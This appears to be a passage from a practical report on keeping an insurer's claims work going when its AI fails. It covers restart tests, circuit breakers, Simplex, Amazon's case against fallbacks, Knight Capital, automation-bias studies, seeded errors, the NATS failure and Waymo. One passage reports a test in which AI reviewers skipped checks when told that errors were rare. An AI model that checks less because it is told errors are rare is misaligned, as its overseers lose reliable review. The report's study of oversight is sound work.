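When the AI starts answering again, the insurer doesn't yet know whether it can trust the answers. After a short outage there is little reason to doubt them, and the daily sample is probably a sufficient check. After silent degradation or a deliberate shutdown, the AI may have been answering all along, so getting answers now doesn't show that they are reliable. The restored service may also fail again. On the evening of 12 November, Microsoft described its restored servers as stable, but a couple of hours later it admitted that they could stop responding once traffic reached them.

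The runbook sets four conditions for a return after wrong decisions or a long absence:

- The AI has answered test requests without errors for two hours.
- Someone has found the cause, or has at least ruled out the insurer's own data and instructions.
- The AI has decided 200 claims that handlers have already decided, without seeing their answers, and made no more than eight mistakes.
- The claims manager, who answers for the decisions, has approved the return in writing.

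At its normal error rate of 2 per cent, the AI would pass the test of 200 claims about 98 times in 100, and at 10 per cent it would almost always fail. At 4 per cent it would still pass about six times in ten, so handlers should go on checking a larger sample than usual for some weeks. The test should include plenty of ordinary claims, since handlers mostly see urgent ones during an outage. If the AI and a handler disagree, a second handler has to decide which was right.

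The insurer then sends the AI a tenth of new claims for an hour, half for the next hour, and then all of them. Handlers keep the urgent claims until the backlog is cleared. After a one-day outage, the backlog is 1,920 claims. If the AI can decide 600 claims an hour and 300 new ones arrive each hour, the insurer can release 300 old claims an hour and clear the backlog in under six and a half hours. Releasing them all at once might exceed the supplier's limits and cause a second failure.

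### Reconciling the decisions

*Reconciliation* means bringing the records made during the disruption into line with the main system. After a one-day outage, the handlers have up to 480 decisions to enter. At two minutes each, that takes 16 hours, or a day's work for two handlers. A colleague compares the payment numbers with the bank's records and looks for claims that the AI left half finished and claims that customers sent twice. If the AI and a handler both decided a claim, the decision the customer received first stands, unless it wrongly refused the claim.

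After silent degradation, the runbook also requires handlers to recheck every decision the AI has made since the sample last passed three days in a row. A single pass is weak evidence, because an AI with an error rate of 10 per cent would still pass on 43 per cent of days. It would pass on three given days in a row only about 8 per cent of the time. This rule would miss a milder decline, so handlers also review any earlier claims that customers have complained about.

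The incident can end once customers have their decisions, but the problem record stays open until someone has explained the failure. According to AXELOS, the last task in returning to normal is to restore the organisation's ability to invoke its plan again. For the insurer, that means printing new forms, charging the laptop and replacing its list of policies, since the AI could fail again the same week.

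## Can conventional software take over from an AI system?

Under the insurer's runbook, 12 handlers make almost all the decisions. Conventional software only detects the failure and picks out the urgent claims, but it could also decide some claims. It can seldom replace the AI entirely, because businesses often buy AI for work that nobody could reduce to written rules, such as interpreting a customer's letter about a burst pipe. Even so, the simple cases may make up a large share of the work.

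### Substitutes for the AI

A smaller model or a competitor's model is still AI, so it does not count as a non-AI fallback. Thoughtworks (2026), a technology consultancy, warns that different models give different results, so a business needs to prepare tests for each one it might use. Thoughtworks suggests getting the same model through a different host instead. That should save much of the testing, but it may not help if the supplier withdraws the model.

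*Cached answers* are saved copies of the AI's earlier answers. The insurer can reuse them without AI, and they suit questions that many customers ask, such as how to report a burst pipe. They are little use for deciding claims, because each claim has its own facts. They can also preserve the AI's mistakes, so an answer saved during silent degradation may still be wrong after the supplier has fixed the fault.

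Software that follows written rules uses no AI, as long as no learned model prepares its data. Thoughtworks describes a search tool that goes back to ordinary keyword searches and tells users that the advanced features are offline. The results may be worse, but people can still find things.

A queue is the most independent of AI, since it needs only storage. It makes no wrong decisions because it makes none at all.

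### A small rule set for claims

Suppose the insurer writes a program that approves an ordinary claim of up to $500 if it meets all these conditions:

- The policy was in force on the date of the damage.
- The policy covers the kind of damage that the customer ticked on the form.
- The customer has made no other claim in the past year.
- The customer has attached a repair bill.
- The customer's bank details have not changed in the past 90 days.

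Any other claim goes into the queue. The program never rejects a claim, because a failed condition may mean only that the customer forgot to attach the bill.

If 30 per cent of the 2,160 ordinary claims pass, the program approves 648 a day. The insurer can estimate the program's accuracy by running it on old claims that handlers decided. Suppose 5 per cent of its approvals are wrong because it can check whether a customer has attached a bill, but not whether the bill is for the right house.

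| | AI | Fixed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary claims decided each day | 2,160 | 648 |
| Wrong decisions per 100 | 2 | 5 |
| Kinds of mistake | Wrong approvals and wrong refusals | Wrong approvals only |

The rules would make about 32 wrong payments a day, while the AI would get about 13 of the same claims wrong. At an average of $300 a claim, the rules' wrong payments would total about $9,700 a day, or $15 for each claim the rules decide.

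They would also gain the insurer only about a day. Without them, about 1,440 ordinary claims would reach the ten-day limit undecided at the end of the twelfth day. Using them would cut that number to 144, but about 1,400 claims would reach the limit undecided a day later. The insurer would still need 32 more handlers to keep up with every claim, compared with 48 without them.

Suppose that raising the limit to $1,000 led the program to approve 972 claims a day, averaging $550, and that it got 8 per cent wrong. The extra 324 decisions would add about $33,000 a day in mistaken payments, or roughly $100 per extra decision. A handler who earns $50,000 and decides 10,000 claims a year costs $5 a claim. The insurer should therefore keep the limit low and hire temporary handlers as soon as it can.

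It should also leave the rules off during short outages, when waiting does customers little harm. The natural time to turn them on is when the manager invokes the continuity plan. A daily cap on the program's payments, perhaps $250,000, would limit the losses if criminals discovered the rules and sent in hundreds of claims for $499.

### How a circuit breaker switches

Software can detect an outage with a *circuit breaker*, which blocks calls to an outside service after repeated failures. *Circuit Breaker*, an article on Martin Fowler's website, credits Michael Nygard's book *Release It* with popularising the idea. Without a breaker, a program waiting for a failed service may run out of memory or connections, and other parts of the system may then fail too.

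Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern* describes three states, with names from electrical circuits, in which current flows only when the circuit is closed:

1. **Closed:** Calls go through to the AI, and the breaker counts recent failures. If too many calls fail within a set time, it opens.
2. **Open:** The breaker rejects every call at once, without contacting the AI, and a timer runs.
3. **Half-open:** When the timer ends, the breaker lets a few trial calls through. If they succeed, it closes. If any of them fails, it opens again and restarts the timer.

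The thresholds vary. The table compares settings that might suit the insurer with the defaults in Resilience4j's *CircuitBreaker* (the manual for a Java library) and Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Policy Fine-tuning Best Practice* (2025).

| | Resilience4j | Microsoft .NET | Insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens when | 50% of the last 100 calls fail | 10% of calls in 30 seconds fail | 5 of the last 10 calls fail |
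| Fewest calls it needs to judge | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Stays open for | 60 seconds | 5 seconds | 5 minutes |

The insurer cannot copy the defaults, because it receives only one claim every 12 seconds. Microsoft's breaker would never open, because it requires 100 claims in 30 seconds and would receive only two or three. With Resilience4j's settings, the breaker would open ten minutes after a total failure began, or 20 minutes if the program had just restarted.

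Microsoft considers traffic below one call a second too light to justify a breaker, because a few calls are weak evidence of a failure. The insurer can accept a few false alarms, and it could collect more evidence by sending the AI a test request every few seconds.

Suppose the AI stops working at 10:00 and recovers at 10:34. The fifth failed claim opens the breaker at about 10:01. Urgent claims go to the handlers, and ordinary claims wait. The breaker tries the AI every five minutes until 10:36, when three claims in a row succeed and the breaker closes. By then, about 175 claims have bypassed the AI, 17 or 18 of them urgent.

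Microsoft suggests that an open breaker can record the requests it blocks in a journal and replay them later. The insurer would first need to remove from the journal any claim that a handler had already decided, or the AI would decide it again.

### Why an error counter misses bad answers

A circuit breaker counts failed calls and slow responses, not wrong decisions. If the AI's share of wrong decisions rose from 2 to 10 per cent, it would make 240 wrong decisions a day, but the breaker would still record all 2,400 calls as successful.

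This weakness also affects deliberate shutdowns. If the AI were paying the wrong accounts and the manager stopped it by opening the breaker in the ordinary way, the AI would answer the trial calls promptly five minutes later, and the breaker would resume sending it normal calls. Resilience4j has a separate "forced open" state, which blocks every call until someone changes it. The manager's stop button should use this state.

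Programmers can set a breaker to detect some bad answers. Microsoft's version lets them count particular results as failures, so the insurer could include any decision that pays more than the customer claimed or sends money to an account not on file. Software can also detect unusual patterns. If the AI normally refuses one urgent claim in eight, an alarm could sound when it refuses a quarter of the last 100. But these checks would miss a wrong decision that looked plausible, or a rise in wrong refusals offset by a rise in wrong approvals, so handlers would still have to read a sample of decisions.

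### The Simplex architecture

Engineers who control machines have a way to switch to a fallback before harm occurs. The *Simplex architecture*, developed by the computer scientist Lui Sha, pairs a complex controller that performs well but can't be fully verified with a simple, verified one. A monitor gives control to the simple controller when the complex one is about to put the machine into an unsafe state. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the architecture was originally meant for testing new controllers safely and updating control systems while they were running. Engineers now also use it with deep learning.

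*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) introduces the idea with two sorting programs. One is fast but too complex to verify, and the other is slow but proven correct. The system lets the fast program rearrange a list but not add, delete or change any item. It then checks that the result is in order, which takes much less work than sorting. If the fast program gives a wrong answer or takes too long, the slow one sorts the list, so the final answer is always correct.

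A flight computer can check whether the aircraft would remain stable after a steering command, even when it cannot check whether the command is correct. Simplex therefore rejects any command that might lead to instability and allows the rest. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a real example. It has sophisticated control software and a simpler backup derived from the Boeing 747, whose control methods had been in use for over 25 years. The main software should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the backup can handle.

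The monitor has to act before the danger point. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, seminar slides on Sha's 2001 article of the same name, Foo compares this to braking before a car reaches a wall. The stopping distance is v² ÷ 2a, where v is the car's speed and a is its deceleration. A car travelling at 20 metres a second and slowing by 5 metres a second every second needs 40 metres to stop. If the monitor takes a tenth of a second to react, the car travels another 2 metres, so the monitor must start reacting at least 42 metres from the wall.

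The states from which the simple controller can still recover form the *recovery region*. For more complicated machines, engineers can find this region with a Lyapunov function, a formula similar to a measure of energy. Its value falls while the simple controller is running, so a machine that starts inside the region stays there and settles. The protection depends on the accuracy of these calculations, as *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) points out for switching conditions calculated in advance. If the region is too small, the monitor will switch more often than necessary.

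Simplex supports two choices that the insurer has already made. The first is to fall back on a reduced service. This can be a proper fallback because the simple controller need not do everything the complex one does, which *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls fundamental to the design. The second is to use a program of fixed rules as the backup instead of a second model. A backup that works differently is less likely to share the main system's faults. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) gives this as a reason to combine different methods, since copies of a learned component can all have the same design fault.

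But several of the design's assumptions fail in an office:

| Assumption | An aircraft | The insurer's claims |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor can measure how close danger is | Holds: instruments report speed, height and angle | Fails: someone has to examine a claim to know whether a refusal is wrong |
| A model predicts the result of the next action | Holds: engineers have equations of motion | Fails: no equation predicts what a refusal will do to a family |
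| There is time to switch before the harm | Holds if the monitor switches early enough | Fails: a single decision can do all the harm |
| The backup can restore safety | Holds inside the recovery region | Fails: fixed rules cannot get a payment back |
| The backup acts in time | Holds if engineers have verified its timing | Holds for fixed rules, but people may be too slow |
| The complex part cannot corrupt the backup | Holds if engineers keep the two apart | Holds only if the AI cannot change the backup's data |

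The difficulty is greater for AI agents. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) says that applying such safety designs to agents built on language models is "non-trivial", because these agents fail through faulty reasoning and ignored instructions rather than broken hardware. How to adapt the designs is still an open question.

The insurer can still use Simplex for quantities that build up, such as the total it has paid out that day. Before sending each payment, conventional software could add it to the total, counting payments approved but not yet sent, and stop the AI if the new total exceeded a limit. This would limit the loss if many payments were wrong, though it would not show whether any single payment was right.

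### Amazon's argument against fallbacks

Some engineers would advise the insurer not to build a software fallback. Jacob Gabrielson, an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), explains in *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* why Amazon almost never uses fallbacks. He says in a 2019 blog post with the same title that he developed the argument from an internal document he wrote in 2006.

Gabrielson defines a fallback as a different mechanism for achieving the same result. He prefers *failover*, which means repeating the task on another copy of the same service. He objects that fallbacks are hard to test, because engineers can make one part fail but can seldom reproduce an overload across many machines. A fallback can also fail or make the outage worse. Since it rarely runs, a bug may stay hidden for years, until the engineers have forgotten how the fallback works.

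His main example is an outage of Amazon's shopping website in about 2001. Amazon had begun to show shipping speeds for every product, and some pages listed 25 or more products. The database that held the speeds could not handle so many requests, so each web server got the speeds from a *cache*, a program that kept copies. If its cache failed, the server queried the database directly.

This worked for months. Then all the caches failed at about the same time, and every web server queried the database at once. The database locked up, and the whole website went down because the servers were waiting for it. Amazon's warehouses worldwide used the same database, so they stopped too. Without the fallback, the only problem would have been that customers couldn't see shipping speeds.

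An insurer could make a similar mistake with people. Suppose it also uses AI to answer 1,500 customer questions a day, and its claims handlers take over the questions when that AI fails. At four minutes each, the questions would take 100 hours a day, but the 12 handlers work a total of only 96. A failure of the question-answering AI would therefore stop urgent claims as well, so cached answers would be a safer fallback.

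Amazon prefers to make the main system more reliable, or to let the program that made the request handle the error, such as by trying again. It also sends data out before anyone needs it. For example, its servers receive security credentials that stay valid for many hours, so they can keep working if the system that delivers the credentials breaks. Amazon can also turn a fallback into a failover by running both methods all the time and using the answers from each.

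These alternatives suit Amazon better than they suit the insurer. Amazon controls its own systems and can improve them, but the insurer cannot repair its supplier's model or stop a government from ordering its withdrawal. Retrying is useless once the model has been withdrawn. The insurer can still send data out in advance, as it does when it copies its list of policies to the laptop. The evidence is also limited to one company's experience, with one outage described in detail and no count of the times a fallback helped. Gabrielson accepts that some fallbacks are necessary. If an airport's display boards fail, staff have to write the flights on whiteboards, even though these are hard to read and update.

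He also argues that effort usually does more good in the main system than in a rarely used fallback. A simple model from Sha's 2001 article, which Foo summarises, helps show when this is true. It gives a program's reliability as R = e^(−C/E), where C is its complexity and E is the effort spent on it. With a complexity of 1 and an effort of 10, a program works about 90 per cent of the time. Suppose a business splits that effort equally between the main program and a fallback a tenth as complex. The main program's reliability drops to 82 per cent, but the fallback's is 98 per cent. If a perfect check catches every failure and the two fail independently, together they work 99.6 per cent of the time.

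Without the check, the business would not know when to switch and would get only 82 per cent, which is worse than having no fallback. These percentages are not forecasts, because perfect checks and independent failures are rare and real fallbacks usually do only part of the job. But they suggest that a simple fallback helps most during outages, which software can detect easily. Its usefulness against silent degradation is limited by how well the business checks the AI's answers.

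Most of Gabrielson's objections need not apply to the insurer's rule set if it stays simple, adds no work to systems already strained by the AI's failure, and is used regularly. Gabrielson accepts an essential fallback if it runs on real work as often as possible.

The insurer could send 5 per cent of its ordinary claims, or 108 a day, through the rules first. The rules would approve about 32 and pass the rest to the AI. Because the rules make three more mistakes per 100 claims than the AI, this would cause about one extra wrong payment a day. The insurer would learn within a day or two if a change to the claim form had broken the rules program, while the AI was still available to process claims. It would still need full drills for the handlers.

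### Knight Capital's rollback

Going back to earlier software, another kind of fallback, can also do harm. The American trading firm Knight Capital learned this on 1 August 2012, when it lost more than $460 million in a failure that lasted about 45 minutes and did not involve AI. *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes what happened. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings and agreed to pay $12 million, as the SEC (2013) announced.

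Knight used a program to divide customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the market. It stopped using a feature called Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the function that notified Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not retest the feature. In July 2012 it installed new code to replace Power Peg, activated by the same signal, but a technician missed one of the eight servers.

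When trading opened, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the signal activated Power Peg, which no longer detected when an order was complete and kept sending more orders. While looking for the cause, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven working servers. New orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too. The SEC found that removing the code "worsened the problem", but did not estimate how much of the loss the removal caused.

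Simple checks could have limited the damage. Knight received 212 customer orders and sent out millions, but nothing compared the two numbers and stopped the program. Before the market opened, Knight's system had also sent staff 97 emails mentioning "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

Knight lost nearly $7.5 million after a disaster recovery exercise in October 2011 because one of its trading desks mistakenly kept using the test data when the market opened on Monday. To prevent a similar mistake, the insurer should mark its practice claims so that the payment system rejects them.

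The SEC also criticised Knight for giving its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. The staff were still looking for the fault while the orders were going out. The insurer's runbook already includes such guidance, so its engineers can look for the fault, and test an older version if necessary, while payments are on hold.

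## Can people overrule the AI or take over its work?

Fixed rules can approve only the simplest claims, so the insurer still depends on its 12 handlers to correct the AI when it gets a claim wrong and to decide claims themselves when it is unavailable. Experiments suggest that people often accept an AI's mistakes even when they have the training to spot them. When handlers take over the AI's work, the main limit is how many of them there are, because even 12 good ones can decide only one claim in five.

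### What a reviewer needs

Besides formal authority, a reviewer needs time to examine the case, evidence to judge it, and no reason to fear for her job if she disagrees with the AI. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, tells organisations in *Human review* to give reviewers a manageable caseload and enough independence to influence senior managers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that overriding the AI should carry "no career cost under a throughput metric", where a throughput metric is a target for the number of cases someone finishes. If the insurer rewarded handlers for reviews per hour, a handler who approved a refusal in one minute would look 12 times as productive as one who spent 12 minutes reading the file.

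*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements where a reviewer is present but lacks what she needs to do the job. It recommends testing whether reviewers have the time, evidence, authority and protection to disagree.

Time is usually the most expensive of these. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which is mainly about policing, argues that an organisation cannot automate its analysis, keep all the savings and also have people check the analysis properly, because checking takes the time that the AI was meant to save. At the insurer, for example, reviewing all 2,400 daily claims at 12 minutes each would take 480 hours, a full day's work for the 60 handlers it used to employ.

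The argument is weaker if the insurer reviews only the riskiest decisions, such as its 30 urgent refusals a day, or if checking is quicker than deciding. AI can also sometimes speed up checking. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether court cases met the requirements for a ruling against someone who had not responded to a lawsuit. With an AI assistant, their accuracy rose by 6.0 per cent and they spent over 25 per cent less time on each requirement.

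Two AI systems with almost the same accuracy can also need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work and 29.6 per cent of the other's. At the insurer, handlers would have to review 941 claims a day with the first system or 710 with the second, both more than they could manage.

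### Accepting wrong advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning. The review also describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. On the mammograms with wrong suggestions, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced readers.

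Training people to use AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, calls these errors subtle but says that trained doctors should be able to identify them.

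Doctors with error-free recommendations averaged 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the faulty set averaged 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. This is an average over all six cases, so if the three sound recommendations helped both groups equally, scores on the three cases with faulty ones must have been about 28 points lower. About 70 per cent of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, so the effect on those who read the errors may have been larger. The trial had no group working without AI, so it does not establish whether the doctors would have done better by ignoring ChatGPT.

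A later study, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), did compare doctors' answers with and without AI. In it, 46 dermatology doctors each answered 16 questions alone, then could change their answers after seeing an AI's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. When the AI was right and a doctor had been wrong, the doctor adopted the correct answer 64.3 per cent of the time. But when the AI was wrong and the doctor had been right, the doctor kept the correct answer 64.6 per cent of the time, so doctors gave up more than a third of the correct answers that the AI contradicted.

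Doctors who saw no support for the AI's wrong answer in its sources kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought at least one source supported the AI kept theirs in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign convincing sources at random, so the exact rates are uncertain. Still, if the insurer's AI attaches a policy clause to each refusal, the manager should expect handlers to trust a refusal with a plausible clause, even when the clause does not apply.

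People may also be overconfident in their checking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* mentions a study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent, who felt confident even though they missed hidden defects. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a particular fault. A handler makes the same mistake if she reads the AI's summary for obvious errors but never opens the repair bill.

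### Ways to reduce automation bias

One remedy is to withhold the AI's verdict. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports a fact-checking experiment that compared several ways of presenting an AI's help on statements the AI was unsure about. Showing only the evidence and search results was the one method that improved people's accuracy when the AI was right without reducing it when the AI was wrong. The insurer could show a handler the bill, photographs and policy, and reveal the AI's decision only after she had made her own. Each review would then take her the full 12 minutes.

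Another remedy is to warn people about doubtful answers. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a red, amber or green light for each case. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, although the true effect could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The light's colour came from the average rating of three other language models, so it would help little with a mistake that all the models shared and would be unavailable during an outage that affected those three.

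Telling reviewers how accurate the AI is can backfire if the figure is out of date. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a test in which the reviewers were apparently AI models. When told that 3 per cent of drafts contained errors, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews. When told the true figure, 30 per cent, they looked something up in every review. Human reviewers might react differently, but a handler who has heard for a year that the AI is 98 per cent accurate has an obvious reason to check less, and the AI's accuracy could fall during that time without anyone noticing.

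### Rejecting correct advice

Reviewers can also overrule an AI that is right. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains that people may ignore accurate recommendations or avoid a system altogether, which Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey called *algorithm aversion* in 2015. In some settings, this may be more common than accepting wrong advice. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of quiz teams that could consult AI, the teams missed 3.9 per cent of their chances to benefit from correct advice. Wrong advice misled them in only 1.7 per cent of the cases where they had started with the right answer. This rate rose above 10 per cent when two AIs gave the same wrong answer, so agreement from a second supplier's model could make a reviewer too confident.

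Judges often depart from the recommendations of software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. In one study covered by *Man and machine* (2026), they followed the recommendations 70 per cent of the time. Another found that only a subset of judges outperformed the software. Judges may not follow a tool more closely as they gain experience with it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2018 study in which judges in Kentucky adjusted to a tool's recommendations and then drifted back to their old habits.

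Doctors sometimes add little to what an AI can do alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Compared with doctors who had no access to a language model, those with access scored only 2 points higher, while the model alone scored 16 points higher. That model is now old, but *AI Consilium* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a 2026 trial. Doctors working with AI did better than doctors with ordinary resources, but the trial did not show that they did better than the AI alone.

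The insurer should therefore count bad overrides as well as missed errors. Of its 30 urgent refusals a day, 28 are normally correct and two are wrong. Suppose the handlers reverse both wrong refusals but also 10 per cent of the correct ones. They would then make an average of 2.8 mistakes a day, compared with the AI's two. The insurer may still prefer this, because a wrong approval costs it money, while a wrong refusal may leave a family without shelter. Where both kinds of error do similar harm, the same handlers would make the process worse.

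### Testing reviewers with seeded errors

The number of overrides shows little on its own. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that people who simply comply with an accurate system can perform well without being able to tell its good advice from its bad. The insurer therefore cannot tell from its log alone whether a month without reversals means that the AI improved or that handlers were careless.

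A manager can mix known errors, called *seeded errors*, into real work to find out how many the reviewers catch. The ICO suggests a similar test called "mystery shopping", in which an organisation gives reviewers deliberately misleading information to check that their input is meaningful.

The insurer could add one wrong refusal a day, or 22 a month, to the urgent reviews. A senior handler could adapt these from old claims that the AI wrongly refused, and mark them so no letter or payment goes out. They should be about as hard to spot as the AI's real mistakes. They should also arrive at unpredictable times, as in the Pakistani trial, which put its cases in random order.

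| Real refusals reversed in a month | Seeded errors caught | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 of 22 | The AI has improved |
| None | 2 of 22 | Handlers are approving refusals without reading them |
| 22 | 11 of 22 | The AI is making its usual mistakes, and handlers miss half of them |
| 200 | 21 of 22 | The AI has got worse, or handlers are reversing correct refusals |

In the third row, the handlers catch half the seeded errors. If they also catch half the real ones, their 22 correct reversals mean the AI wrongly refused about 44 customers, and about 22 of them did not get help they were owed. In the last row, the insurer needs a second handler to recheck some of the reversals, because seeded errors do not show whether people are overruling correct decisions. The insurer could also seed a few correct refusals that look doubtful.

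A month of seeded errors can expose careless reviewing, but it is too short to show that handlers miss very few errors. If handlers miss a share *q* of all errors, their chance of catching *n* in a row is (1 − *q*)^*n*, which falls to about 5 per cent when *n* is 3 ÷ *q*. *Counting the Bandages* uses this as a rule of thumb for deciding when a business can safely stop reviewing an AI's work. To be reasonably sure that its handlers miss fewer than 5 per cent of errors, the insurer would need them to catch 60 seeded errors in a row, which would take nearly three months.

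Seeding also corrects for a weakness of the experiments. In the trials with deliberate errors, 30 to 50 per cent of the relevant recommendations were wrong, but on a normal day only two of the insurer's 30 urgent refusals are. People tend to miss what they are looking for more often when it is rare, so the experiments may overstate how alert reviewers would be at work. Handlers should know that some errors are seeded, but not which ones, and the manager should use the results to adjust caseloads and training. If she punishes people for missing a seeded error, they may start reversing every refusal that looks even slightly doubtful.

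### Taking over the insurer's claims

With its 12 handlers deciding 480 claims a day, the insurer falls behind by 1,920 a day without the AI, so 5,760 are waiting after three days. The insurer can calculate how long it will take to catch up:

Days to clear the backlog = claims waiting ÷ (claims decided a day − new claims a day)

If the restored AI can decide 3,000 claims a day and 2,400 new ones arrive daily, it can clear only 600 backlogged claims a day. The backlog then takes 9.6 days to clear, more than three times as long as the failure lasted. The runbook was based on a faster AI that could decide 600 claims an hour, or 4,800 in an eight-hour day.

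| Working days without AI | Claims waiting | Days to clear at 3,000 a day | Days to clear at 4,800 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,920 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 5,760 | 9.6 | 2.4 |
| 12 | 23,040 | 38.4 | 9.6 |

The AI's spare capacity matters as much as the number of handlers, so the insurer should ask its supplier about capacity limits before a failure happens. The insurer can also keep its handlers deciding claims after the AI returns. They could decide 430 claims a day while still spending ten hours a day checking the sample, which would cut the 9.6 days to 5.6.

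Customers who claim after the AI returns also have to wait. If the AI processes the oldest claims first and the handlers have gone back to their other work, someone who submits an ordinary claim on the morning the AI returns is behind 5,760 others and waits nearly two days. That is well within the ten-day limit, but the insurer should not announce that service is back to normal.

These figures hold only if every handler is at work and decides 40 claims a day. Handlers who are out of practice may be slower. At 30 claims each, they would decide 360 a day, which is still enough to cover the urgent ones. If they each decided fewer than 20, they could not finish even the urgent claims.

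The same people also have to overrule the AI and take over its work, so time spent on one is not available for the other. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) points out that how much people rely on an AI changes how fast they work, and therefore how long customers wait. The insurer's handlers spend 16 of their 96 working hours each day reviewing urgent refusals and checking the daily sample. If the manager lost confidence in the AI and ordered a review of all refusals, the reviews and the sample would take 70 hours a day, assuming the AI refused one claim in eight overall. The insurer should include those hours in the cost of the AI.

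### The UK air traffic failure of August 2023

On 28 August 2023, people had to take over from the system that processes flight plans for UK air traffic controllers. The system was conventional software, but taking over its work raised the same problems of volume as taking over from an AI. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) traces the failure to one flight from Los Angeles to Paris. Its route included Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which has the same three-letter code as Deauville in France. The software confused the two and calculated that the aircraft would leave UK airspace before entering it. It then shut down to avoid sending controllers corrupt data.

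The backup received the same flight plan and did the same thing, so both systems were off within about 20 seconds. The backup had its own power supply, data feed and equipment room, but it ran the same software as the main system. It could have helped if a machine had broken, but not when the software could not handle the data.

In busy periods, the automatic system typically processed 700 to 800 flight plans an hour. Staff could enter about 60 an hour by hand, using seven terminals. NATS, the air traffic control company, had provided terminals and training only for the usual task of correcting the few plans that the software rejected. Staff at its other control centre also had terminals, but no training in entering complete plans.

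Controllers still had four hours of flight data in storage, but the data lost accuracy as aircraft changed speed, height and route. NATS told the review that it would have to restrict flights after about two hours in any case, because by then there would be more changes than staff could enter. The failure began at 08:32, according to The Independent. At 11:00, UK airspace was limited to 360 flights an hour. The limit fell to 60 at 12:20 and 30 at 13:00, as staff concentrated on updating the data for aircraft already in the air. NATS lifted the last restrictions at 18:03.

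The review found that no safety incidents had resulted directly from the failure, so the manual fallback protected passengers in the air, but it could not keep most passengers moving. The failure affected over 700,000 people and probably cost £75 million to £100 million in total. Fixing it took longer than it might have because engineers did not contact the software's manufacturer for more than four hours. The manufacturer estimates that it then found a solution within 30 minutes.

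NATS calculated that replacing 80 per cent of the automatic capacity by hand would take about 200 more staff and cost £10.75 million a year. Preventing the whole loss from one failure on this scale every seven to nine years would have covered that cost. However, the staff would have replaced only part of the capacity, and NATS expected them to make more mistakes, which it considered an unacceptable safety risk. The reviewers agreed that a full manual fallback was not justified on grounds of safety or cost, and recommended that NATS look for smaller improvements that would keep more flights moving for longer.

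### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

Waymo's driverless taxis had a different problem on 20 December 2025, when the AI kept working but sent people more requests for help than they could handle. A fire at an electrical substation had cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out. The outage affected 130,000 customers at one point, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

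Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go. On the day of a power cut, they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions. As the power cut continued into the evening, however, requests came faster than staff could answer them, and cars stood in the road waiting. Waymo eventually paused its service in the area.

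More than 1,500 cars stalled for two minutes or longer, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Waymo said at a hearing in March that it employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles across the country, so even with every operator on duty, there would be only one for about every 43 vehicles. But SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, says the company declined to disclose the ratio of operators to vehicles at the same hearing, so the ratio that evening is uncertain.

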